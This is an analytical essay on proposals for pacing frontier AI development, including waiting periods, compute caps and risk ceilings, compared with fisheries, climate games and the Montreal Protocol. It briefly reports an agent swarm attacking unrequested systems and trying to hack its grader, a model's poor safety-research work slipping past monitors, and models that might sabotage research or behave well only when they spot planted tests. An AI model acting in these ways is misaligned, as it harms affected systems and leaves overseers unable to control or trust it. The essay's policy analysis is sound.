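During 2026, calls to slow AI development spread from campaigners to the heads of the leading companies, usually under the name "pacing". *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes pacing from a pause, which halts progress. Pacing means choosing the speed of progress, faster when security and institutions can cope and slower when they can't. A moving cap regulates a fishery in the same way, but Leicht complains that nobody has settled how pacing would work for AI.

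Most mechanisms proposed so far restrict how a company uses a new model internally. This choice is based on METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

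### A wait before a model helps build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave this acceleration as one reason to slow down. The other was an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. If slowing down gained "an extra year or two", companies could use the time to improve alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as people intend.

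Two months after that September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a US law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. States could pass stricter rules, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

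The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. During the wait, the company could test the new model and continue its research with older ones. Amodei calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", after the rods that slow a nuclear reaction.

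The wait would apply to every much stronger model, whether or not anyone had found it dangerous. Amodei proposes a separate power to block the training or deployment of dangerous models. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that this power would apply when a model reaches certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. In fisheries terms, the power corresponds to the limit reference point, and the waiting period is a restriction that applies well before that point.

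A waiting period needs rules for when it starts and which models it covers. annawang (2026) proposed such rules earlier in November, in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. The company files a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. Until the wait is over, it may use that version only for safety testing. The wait is 10 days at first and could rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that involve many agents or very long tasks, take longer to surface. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named version early.

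The rule covers a family of models as soon as any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Like the fixed baseline for open models, this stops a company from avoiding the rule by making a series of small improvements.

Under annawang's version, a company may keep training the same model during the wait. Blocking training as well would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. Improved methods would also accumulate during the wait, and the company could then apply them all at once.

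### What Anthropic has done so far

Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. It has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

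On the same day, the company said it had paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause temporarily restricts external deployment as well.

It is unclear how much the training delay achieves. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more. Research continued during the six weeks, so the run will start in January with better methods and make up most of the lost time. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic would have used those weeks for the later stages of training anyway, which evaluators inside the company could determine but outsiders can't.

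The number of days is a poor measure of this delay, though. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the added security is worth having even if the model arrives no later. A stronger objection is that the standard Anthropic is waiting to meet may be too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even the best safety practice that the company aims for "woefully inadequate". If he is right, meeting that standard in January would not make the next model safe.

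### How much time a wait gains

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposed waits in a computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. The model comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

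Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, reports similar results. A wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait delays them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

The effect is small because researchers carry on with the best model that has completed its wait, and that model is only slightly behind the newest one. A simple formula shows how much this costs them. Suppose stronger models double the pace of a company's research every D days. With a wait of W days, research runs at

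2^(−W/D)

of the pace that the newest model would allow. If the pace doubles once a year, a 60-day wait slows research by 11% and a 14-day wait by 3%. The lost time adds up, because a model that arrives late also starts helping with its successor late. That is why a 60-day wait can gain more than 60 days.

The formula also gives Amodei's control rod some support. If the pace of research doubles every 60 days, a 60-day wait cuts that pace by half, so the same wait slows research more as progress speeds up. Without a wait, successive rounds of improvement might take six months, then three, then six weeks, and an unlimited number of them would fit into a year. A 60-day wait limits the number to six. But it doesn't limit how much each round achieves, and a few large rounds could cross a threshold.

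Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two he hoped for. Their 60-day wait gains 2.1 days for each day of waiting, and at that rate an extra year would need a wait of nearly six months. The wait would probably have to be longer still, because the gain per day seems to fall as the wait gets longer, from 2.6 days for the 14-day wait to 2.1 for the 60-day wait.

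These estimates all depend on one model. Gould and Bostock used the same model as Lifland, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and they are for a rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's rule covers only significantly stronger models, so it would probably gain less.

How much a 126-day wait matters depends on how much time is left. If superintelligence were a year away, the wait would add about a third to that time. Lifland calls the idea promising but wants a longer period, which the agency in Amodei's plan could provide. Lifland also sees some value in the 14-day version as practice.

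A wait also gives testers time to find a flaw before the model passes it on to its successor. Suppose a hidden flaw takes 60 days of testing to surface on average, with the same chance of surfacing every day. A 14-day wait would then catch 21% of such flaws, a 60-day wait 63% and a 90-day wait 78%. On these invented numbers, the case for 60 days over 14 is stronger than the simulations suggest, because they count only the benefit of delay.

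### Rationing computing power

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project set out four options in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Lifland and colleagues describe the options as tentative, the product of about a week's work, and suggest starting with the simplest and moving to the harder ones as governments become able to run them.

The first is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company does not release. One way to enforce it is to make companies use all their computing power to run models for customers, leaving none for training. The group regards the pause as a stopgap until there are rules under which training can resume.

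The second option loosens that requirement. For example, a company would have to devote at least 70% of its computing power to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, which leaves no more than 5% for everything else. Auditors would check that the company had published all the code and results from the safety research, with few exceptions, so they would not have to judge whether a project really was safety research. If a company used the 25% to make its models more capable, its rivals would get the discoveries too.

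The government would also measure how capable the models were becoming and adjust the minimum shares accordingly. This makes the second option a moving cap, although Lifland and colleagues give no formula for the adjustment.

A later version limits the research directly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. Companies could then use no more than a fixed share of their computing power for research that makes models more capable. In the paper's example, a company starts with 64% of its computing power on such research and 19% on serving customers. One possible reallocation changes those shares to 19% and 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI research by a year. They expect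 even that to be too little on its own, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

If a cap limits research to a fixed share of an AI company's computing power, the amount allowed grows every year because companies keep adding chips. In fisheries, by contrast, a fixed share allows a smaller catch when the stock shrinks. If a company's total computing power doubles every year, 15% of it will exceed 64% of its original total after just over two years. A regulator would have to keep lowering the share or cap the amount instead. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests a fixed amount as one possibility, either zero or 10% of the level at the end of 2026.

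Sorting the jobs is also difficult. Larsen and Dean want to count anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, and they admit there are many edge cases. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful.

### Older models only

Under the third option, companies would have to wait, perhaps nine months, after a model finished training before using it for AI research. This is a much longer version of Amodei's wait. By the formula above, if stronger models double the pace of research every year, a nine-month lag would slow research by about 40%.

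A model might one day be able to sabotage research, or to shape its successor to serve the older model's goals. The lag is also meant to delay that danger by having companies use only older models. Westover would accept a six-month lag as a stopgap.

An auditor can check a model's age more easily than its capability or the purpose of a job. But age is a poor measure of danger. If models became much more capable within one nine-month period, the rule would still let the resulting model into the research when that period ended. Lifland and colleagues recommend choosing either the compute shares or the lag, not both.

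### A ceiling on risk

The group's fourth option is to limit risk directly, which they think would be best if governments could do it well. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's activities, and the law would set a ceiling. Their example is keeping existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably permanent, below 1% a month.

That sounds low until it accumulates. If the risk is 1% every month, the chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe is 0.99 multiplied by itself twelve times, or 0.886. The yearly risk is therefore

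1 − 0.99¹² = 11.4%

If the risk of a catastrophe stayed at a ceiling of 1% a month, the chance of one within five years would be 45%. If the ceiling applied to each company separately, and four companies each ran an independent risk of 1% a month, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be 38%. To keep the combined yearly risk at 1%, the ceiling on combined monthly risk would have to be about 0.08%.

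The number was only an example, and the form of the limit matters more. ICES accepts a 5% chance in any year that a stock is below its limit, since most stocks can recover. Extinction is permanent, so the risk of it adds up much as carbon dioxide does, and a cap on the rate doesn't limit the total. A risk budget would limit the total. If lawmakers decided that 5% was the most they would ever accept, companies creating a 1% risk each month would use it up in five months. They would then have to stop or find a way to work at almost no risk.

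An advantage of a risk ceiling is that it rewards companies for reducing the danger by whatever means they like. Lifland and colleagues mention AI methods that are safer but only a tenth as efficient. No company would adopt them alone, but several might agree to adopt them together under a ceiling.

Nobody can measure a 1% risk of extinction. Westover objects that developers don't yet know, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a very capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on judgement, with a great deal of money depending on the answer, and companies might carry on as before with official approval. Westover also argues that rules which apply only when a model looks dangerous start slowing development too late, and do nothing about theft of the methods for building it. Lifland and colleagues concede that subjective assessments leave room for government abuse or incompetence.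 Their fourth option is better seen as a goal for the science of risk assessment than as a rule anyone could enforce next year.

### Limits that wait for better monitoring

OpenAI's Pachocki wants companies to adopt common limits, set partly by perplexity, that would hold until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete standard, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). He warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027.

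The cap here depends on the quality of the safeguards as well as the size of the activity. The krill fishery's 620,000-tonne cap works this way, staying in force until members agree how to spread a larger catch. Managers introduced it in 1991 and still use it, which shows that a conditional limit can last a long time when the condition is hard to meet. But the krill commission needs every member's consent to raise its cap, whereas Pachocki's limits would depend on voluntary commitments that any company could abandon once it had a model ready to exceed the limits.

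It is therefore important to write the standard down before the limit starts to restrict companies. If they agree only that monitoring must be "good enough", they will end up negotiating what that means at the moment when delay is most damaging. A usable standard would name a test and a score, such as the share of planted sabotage attempts that a company's monitors catch. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research, so a demanding standard would probably hold companies back immediately.

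### Borrowing from bank regulation

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) starts from the rules regulators wrote after the 2008 financial crisis. Under the international standard Basel III, a bank must fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses if loans go bad. Riskier loans require more capital, and regulators can raise the requirement during a lending boom.

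Mehta proposes similar buffers for AI models that companies use internally. An AI company would hold extra safeguards instead of capital, such as more testing, independent audits, isolation from networks and slower rollout. A model's potential for damage would be

C × A × R

where C is the effective computing power that went into training it, A is its autonomy and R is its reach into other systems. A and R run from 0 to 1. A second measure counts hours of expert testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access. A third scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Companies would need larger buffers for models with a high potential for damage, little testing or unstable behaviour.

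The weights keep a company from building up its total with easy hours of testing. With Mehta's placeholder access weights and an independence weight of 0.5 for the company's own staff, 1,000 hours of testing by staff who can only send the model questions count as 100, while 200 hours by independent experts with full access to the model's internals count in full.

The requirements would tighten for everyone during surges. Mehta suggests an index of how fast capabilities are rising across the leading companies, supplemented by dangerous-capability tests that could trigger tighter controls at once. The regulator would have to respond to the index publicly but could decide how far to move the buffers. Mehta thinks this discretion helps because the index doesn't distinguish a dangerous race from harmless progress. Fisheries experience suggests caution, since ministers with discretion kept setting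 cod quotas above the advised levels.

A more technical problem is that Mehta scores autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems so far. If a model has an autonomy score (A) of 0.8 and a rival builds a system with twice the autonomy of the previous leader, the first model's A falls to 0.4 and its damage score halves, although the model hasn't changed. Mehta presents this moving scale as an advantage, but it resembles the northern cod limit that fell as the sea became less productive. Using a fixed scale alongside the relative one would prevent this problem.

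Banks also learned to shrink their required buffers by choosing favourable assumptions. Regulators responded by requiring a bank's own calculation of its risks to be at least 72.5% of the standard one. Mehta likewise proposes that AI companies publish a standard score next to their own.

Mehta acknowledges the limits of the comparison with banking. Auditors have no accounting rule for adding up AI capability the way they add up loans, and no central bank can rescue the world from an AI system that has escaped control. Bank capital also covers losses after they happen, while hours of testing only make a loss less likely. Mehta has not yet run any experiments and says that the ratios and tiers could create false assurance. The proposal's best feature is that it covers multiple companies, so a regulator could notice several of them crossing the same capability threshold within a few months.

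### Less use inside, more use outside

Many of these caps restrict internal deployment and leave external deployment alone. Under Amodei's wait, a company could start selling a model the day its research wait began, unless the government blocked the release. Rules on computing power even increase external deployment. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of computing power that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, or 2.7 times as much. A company forced to make this shift would probably cut prices to fill the capacity.

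This makes sense if the main fear is that AI research will run without people. All of these rules slow such research to some extent, because each limits either the models used in it or the resources behind it. They also partly protect against loss of control, since a less capable research model is less able to corrupt its successor. But the swarm that alarmed Amodei was trying to hack its own grader, which suggests that it was in testing or training. A rule that still allows testing and training would not have prevented that incident.

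Internal caps do almost nothing to reduce mass misuse, and a rule that makes access cheaper may increase it. They could also worsen social dependence, because if prices fall, more offices will hand work to AI and lose the staff who know how to do it without AI. A regulator who adopted the 70% rule would therefore need separate rules for these dangers, such as requiring safeguards against misuse and requiring important institutions to prove that they can still switch the AI off.

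More public use also has benefits. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants to amend Amodei's wait so that no model can help build its successor until the public has used it for at least 90 days. Users would find faults that a company's testers had missed, and developers could correct them before the next generation. Westover has a related worry that rules punishing companies for deploying risky models might lead them to hide their best models and leave the public with a false sense of security.

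Patel's amendment is dangerous because it gives a company a reason to release a model that it ought to keep back. A model with unusual hacking ability might be safe enough to share with selected defenders, but the company couldn't use it for its own research until everyone had access. The amendment works only if the government can still block the release. A model too dangerous for the public would then also be barred from research, which is a much stricter cap than Amodei's. By contrast, Anthropic's current policy has paused general releases, but a new model could still enter the company's own research after 14 days.

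### Scoring the proposals

The table lists each proposal against five features of a good harvest rule. "Always on" means the restriction applies from the start, without waiting for a danger signal. "Delay only" means somebody has estimated how much time the rule gains, but not whether it would keep the world on the safe side of a threshold.

| Proposal | Measured state | Trigger short of the limit | Response fixed in advance | Zero setting | Prior simulation |
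|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's 60–90-day wait | Partly; needs a test of "significantly greater" ability | Always on | Partly; an agency can lengthen it | Only through a separate power to block | Delay only |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Partly | Always on | Yes, but voluntary | No | Delay only |
| Anthropic's training delay | No | No | No | For one training run | Delay only, after the decision |
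| Temporary pause | No | Depends when it starts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Minimum shares of computing power | Yes | Always on | Partly; officials adjust the shares | Yes, at 100% for customers | Delay only, for the 15% version |
| Only older models in research | No; checks age alone | Always on | Yes | No | Delay only, for shorter waits |
| Ceiling on assessed risk | Partly; relies on judgement | No | Partly | Yes | No |
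| Pachocki's common limits | Yes | Partly | Partly; the standard is still missing | Yes, for further scaling | No |
| Mehta's buffers | Partly | Yes | No; officials decide | Partly | No |

The always-on rules have an important advantage over fisheries practice because they don't require anyone to know where the threshold is. The minimum shares of computing power come closest to a complete rule, since auditors can measure them and a regulator can raise them until research stops. They still lack a formula for what happens when capabilities rise faster than expected.

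Such a formula need not be complicated. One could combine Amodei's wait with Pachocki's condition and let the length of the wait depend on how well monitoring works. Suppose outside testers plant sabotage attempts in a company's research and find that its monitors catch a share m of them. The trigger might be 95% and the limit 75%. At or above the trigger, a new model waits 60 days before it can help with research. Between the two, the wait is

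60 × (95 − 75) / (m − 75) days

with m in percent. If the monitors catch 90% of the attempts, the wait is 80 days. At 80% it is 240 days. At 75% or below, or if the company has no recent test result, the model can't help with research at all. The numbers are invented, but a rule of this shape has a trigger, a fixed response and a zero setting, and missing data tighten it.

The rule would still need testing on simulated companies before anyone relied on it. The simulations should include models that behave well whenever they recognise a planted test. If monitors catch 95% of planted attempts but only 70% of real ones, the rule imposes a 60-day wait on a model it ought to block. Simulations could show how often that happens and how far the trigger and the limit would need to rise to allow for it.

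## Dividing the cap and making it hold

A rule like this can restrain one company, or every company under one government. It is harder to restrain parties with no common authority, because each benefits when the others hold back, whether or not it does so itself, a problem economists call free riding.

### When fear of the threshold is enough

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether a shared danger can overcome free riding. They had 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, play a game in groups of ten. Each student could spend up to €11 on poker chips, which represented emissions cuts, although the students were not told this. A student's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Each chip bought paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. Each student first proposed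 a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding. Then all the students bought their chips at the same time.

In one version, the students knew that the group needed exactly 150 chips. The obvious share was 15 each, which cost €6. A student who bought none while the others bought their share would save €6 but lose €15 and another €0.75 in chip payments, ending up €9.75 worse off. Such an agreement needs no enforcement, and eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. All ten avoided it in a version where the threshold was still 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20.

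Cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. An extra €1 chip then reduced the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. Including the €0.05 payment, it was worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to the student who bought it, so no individual had a financial reason to buy one. The groups pledged about 158 chips on average but bought 77, fewer than the lowest possible threshold. Nine of the ten groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 93% chance of it.

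In a second experiment, with 500 students, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, measured how much uncertainty cooperation can survive. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range R chips wide, one more expensive chip is worth

15/R + 0.05 euros

to its buyer. That covers the price of €1 only if R is at most 15.8.

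| Possible threshold | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that made themselves safe | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05, if it completes the 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | None | 18% |

Scientists who narrowed a real threshold from 100–200 to 140–160 would deserve a prize, but in this game the achievement saved nobody.

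Under the formula, raising the loss from €15 to €150 would make a chip worth €1.55 to its buyer even with the widest range, so paying would make sense as long as the others paid too. Governments convinced that losing control of AI would kill everyone could therefore cooperate without knowing where the threshold is. But governments disagree about the size of the loss and about whether there is a threshold at all.

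### Later experiments

Real negotiators meet many times and learn as they go. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 40 groups of six play a ten-round game. Each player started with $40, could pay up to $4 a round into a shared fund, and lost 90% of whatever they had left if the group's total fell short of a threshold. Of the groups that knew the threshold was $120, 90% raised that much, compared with 30% of those told only that it lay between $0 and $240. Some groups received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Of these, 40% reached $120 when the new range was $84–156, and 70% did when it was $108–132.

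The gap between 30% and 70% could still be chance, since each version had only ten groups, but contributions clearly rose after the narrower warning. Only two of the ten groups given that warning paid the $132 ($22 per person) that would have made them completely safe. Early-warning signals perform so badly outside the laboratory that a warning this accurate seems unlikely.

Games about a shared fish stock have given more encouraging results. In *Collective Action and the Risk of Ecosystem Regime Shifts* (2015), Schill, Lindahl and Crépin told groups that fish might breed much more slowly if the stock fell below a certain level, with a probability of 10%, 50%, 90% or 100%. When this slowdown was certain or very likely, groups agreed on a plan more quickly, and groups that agreed early were better at avoiding the slowdown. But the probability had no clear direct effect on how many groups overfished.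 In *Avoiding catastrophic collapse in small-scale fisheries through inefficient cooperation* (2023), Thai fishers who faced a threshold made more agreements than those who didn't, and caught less than they safely could have.

*Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar game played by 256 Colombian fishers in groups of four. A climate event might sharply reduce breeding whenever fewer than 28 fish remained. Fishers who faced this danger caught less than those who didn't, and they kept cooperating even when they didn't know how likely the event was. Rocha and colleagues conclude that telling people about uncertainty is more useful for policy than locating tipping points exactly.

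That conclusion goes too far, because the fishers knew exactly where the threshold was and were unsure only whether it would apply. A group that left 28 fish in the water was safe either way. The German students also cooperated when they were unsure of the size of the loss but knew the location of the threshold. The fishing games do suggest that it helps to have few players who talk face to face and see the state of the stock after every round.

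### Mackerel and blue whiting

Only a few governments fish for north-east Atlantic mackerel, they meet every year, and ICES tells them how the stock is doing. The main parties are the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland, and Russia fishes there too. They generally accept the scientific total as the basis for talks, fail to agree on how to divide it, and then set their own quotas, which add up to more than that total. According to the Marine Stewardship Council's *Mackerel supplies under threat as new scientific advice recommends 77% cut*, catches exceeded the advice by 39% on average over 15 years.

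ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1–8 and 14, and in Division 9.a* (2024) gives the advice for 2025, and The Ecologist's *Mackerel 'at very real risk of collapse'* (2025) gives the estimated catch for that year. The expected catch for 2026 is from NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026).

| Year | Advised maximum (tonnes) | Catch (tonnes) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
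| 2025 | 576,958 | About 755,000 | 31% |
| 2026 | 174,357 | About 400,000 expected | About 130% |
| 2027 | Just under 352,000 | – | – |

The steep cut in the advice for 2026 came after scientists found the spawning stock below its limit reference point, according to the Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *Mackerel Scomber scombrus* (2025). A year later the stock was back above the precautionary limit, Jonassen (2026) reports in *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*. The Blue Marine Foundation, a conservation charity, told NewsIreland.EU that the stock has shrunk by 72% since 2016 and is still below the level that treaties and British law require. Both can be true, because the treaties aim for a stock large enough to give the biggest sustainable catch, which is well above the danger line.

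The advised catch for 2027 is double the 2026 figure but still 11% below what boats were expected to catch in 2026. A government that ignored the 2026 advice has a poor excuse if it now says the scientists were too gloomy, because nobody knew about the better estimate when the boats went out.

If a country with a fifth of the fishery catches an extra 10,000 tonnes, it keeps all the income from those fish, while the other countries bear about four-fifths of the resulting loss in future catches. The countries also disagree about what a fair share is. Since the late 2000s, mackerel have spread north-west into Icelandic, Faroese and Greenlandic waters. Countries that have long fished mackerel want shares based on past catches, and the newcomers want shares based on where the fish are now. A large catch this year also strengthens a country's claim in the next round of talks.

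Governments can agree on a harvest rule and still allow too much fishing, as they have with blue whiting. Norway, the EU, the Faroe Islands, Iceland and the UK have agreed on a long-term strategy that turns each stock estimate into a total catch, but it does not settle which of them must catch less. ICES's *Blue whiting in Northeast Atlantic and adjacent waters* (2025) puts fishing pressure above its target in every year since 2014. In 2025 it was 0.675, more than twice the target of 0.32 and the highest on record, and the spawning stock fell from 5.7 to 4.5 million tonnes. The advised catch for 2026 dropped by 41%, to 851,344 tonnes, according to National Fisherman's *Atlantic mackerel quotas slashed as 2026 catch cuts issued*.

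Outside pressure on the mackerel-fishing countries is growing. European supermarkets have called for a lasting solution (Sturgeon, *Retailers Warn Europe's Fishing Industry to Stop Overfishing*, 2026). In June 2026 the EU, the UK and Iceland closed their ports to Russian vessels carrying more mackerel than an agreed limit (Perishable News, *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel*, 2026). Closing ports makes overfishing less profitable, but the three governments have used this measure against Russia, while the coastal states themselves catch much of the excess.

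### Why the Montreal Protocol held

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Nobody knew what quantity of CFCs the ozone layer could withstand. Governments first agreed to halve production and use by the end of the 1990s. As the scientific findings became more worrying, they decided in 1990 to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they changed the deadline for rich countries to 1996. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the ozone layer is recovering.

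Few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, accounted for about a quarter of world production. Once DuPont and its rivals could sell substitutes, a ban on CFCs threatened them much less. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply with the ban and a fund to help pay for the change. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well.

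The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs between members and non-members, which Barrett and Dannenberg consider decisive. If a country loses more from the restrictions than it gains from free riding, it wants to join, provided it expects the others to join too. The restrictions gave countries a reason to cooperate, as fear of a known threshold did in the laboratory. It is hard to tell from one treaty how much they mattered compared with cheap substitutes, but the two worked together, because a country that could replace CFCs cheaply had little reason to put up with a trade ban.

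Members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on gases the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind even the countries that voted against them. In the krill commission, by contrast, one country can block any change.

In 2018 Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions of the banned gas had been rising since 2012. A year later Rigby, Park and colleagues used air measurements to trace at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. Scientists could detect the cheating without inspecting factories because they could measure the gas in the air.

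| Feature | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | Few | Few developers, and even fewer makers of advanced chips |
| Substitutes | Good ones within a few years | Older or narrower models, for some uses |
| Trade measures | Restrictions on trade with non-members | Possible, through chips |
| Prize for carrying on alone | Small | Possibly economic and military dominance |
| Signs of cheating | In the air | Mostly inside data centres |

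Advanced AI chips come from very few suppliers, as CFCs did, and this was what most helped governments control CFCs. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. Governments that jointly controlled this supply could offer chips only to countries that accept a cap.

American export controls already restrict chip sales to China. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes their aim as impeding China's development of AI. A country could escape Montreal's trade restrictions by joining the treaty, but China can't end the chip controls by accepting a limit, so the controls give it no reason to cooperate, even if they slow its AI development.

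How much a party expects to gain by carrying on alone matters most. A secret stock of CFCs offered no military advantage. In the Magdeburg game, everyone lost equally if the group failed, but a government or company may believe it will come out ahead if it builds the most powerful AI first. With that belief, it would see holding back as a far greater sacrifice than giving up €1 a chip in the game.

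### How much one country can do alone

Amodei's proposed law would bind American companies. Lifland quotes a passage in which Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Amodei has also long argued for strict controls on chip exports to China, which would give American companies more room to slow down. Lifland notes that the November essay hardly mentions international coordination, and infers that Amodei thinks the right domestic choices could make the risks very small.

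The AI Futures Project disagrees. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. The group wants the United States to pause AI research soon, partly to show China that it is serious, and then push hard for an international deal. If China insisted on racing, the group would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

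If American AI companies slow down while China doesn't, their total delay can't exceed their lead without China overtaking them. Suppose they are eight months ahead and both countries normally progress at the same speed. China would catch up if the Americans stopped for eight months or worked at three-quarters speed for 32 months, since either would put them eight months behind their normal schedule.

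Export controls add to this. If they cut China's speed by a fifth, China does four years' work in five. Over those five years, the Americans could fall 20 months behind their normal schedule without being overtaken, because they started eight months ahead and the controls delay China by twelve. The numbers are invented, but they show that Amodei's hope of gaining "an extra year or two" is plausible without China's agreement if the controls work well.

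So the disagreement is mainly about how long it takes to make very capable AI safe. Domestic limits might provide enough time if the work takes two years, but if it takes ten, only an international agreement would.

Nobody knows the answer, and I think that favours starting talks with China now. Talks take years, and a government that waits until it has lost its lead will have nothing left to offer. Controls may also have less effect than calculated. Bornstein and Bedi argue that the chip shortage pushed Chinese developers towards efficiency, and that the company DeepSeek matched the leading models at a fraction of the cost. Stealing an American model's weights would also end the lead immediately.

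In July 2026, in a step towards coordination, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Governments would need such tools before they could promise each other to slow down.

Another of the year's steps, a US–China hotline for AI incidents, addresses a narrower problem. If a swarm of AI agents accidentally attacked foreign computers, a hotline would help the two governments talk before either retaliated, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

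### What a rival can check

A government can find a rival's large data centres from outside and track many advanced chips from the factory to the buyer, though some are smuggled. It can't tell from outside what the chips are used for.

Several proposals for pacing AI would therefore be hard to extend to a rival country. An auditor inside a company can check whether the company is observing a waiting period or a cap on research computing. For China and the United States to check each other's companies in this way, each would have to admit the other's inspectors to data centres that hold commercial and military secrets.

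*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check training runs while revealing less. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The company would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check that the snapshots matched the record. Governments would also track chip sales, so that nobody could train a model on hidden chips. The scheme could catch a large training run that broke the rules, but it would be much less useful against better algorithms that researchers can work out without large training runs.

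The first international cap may have to use a cruder measure than a good domestic cap would, such as the total number of advanced chips in known data centres. This would also restrict harmless uses, and companies would get more out of each chip every year, but rival countries could check compliance by counting chips. Inspections would have to be frequent, because a yearly inspection would come too late if six months of cheating could give a country a decisive lead.

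### Tradable permits for computing power

Even parties that trust each other must decide who gets how much. Under cap-and-trade, a regulator fixes a total, issues permits that add up to it, and lets companies buy and sell them. Bornstein and Bedi propose such a system for AI computing. Their main aims are to cut emissions and to help universities and small companies, which could earn money by using computing power efficiently. They also think that breaking up the concentration of power would make AI safer.

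Trading permits lowers the cost of meeting a cap. Suppose two companies each use 100 units of computing power and the cap is 160. Saving a unit costs the first company $1 and the second $5. If each saves 20 units, the total cost is $120. If the first company saves all 40 and sells 20 permits to the second at $3 each, the total cost is $40 and both companies are better off.

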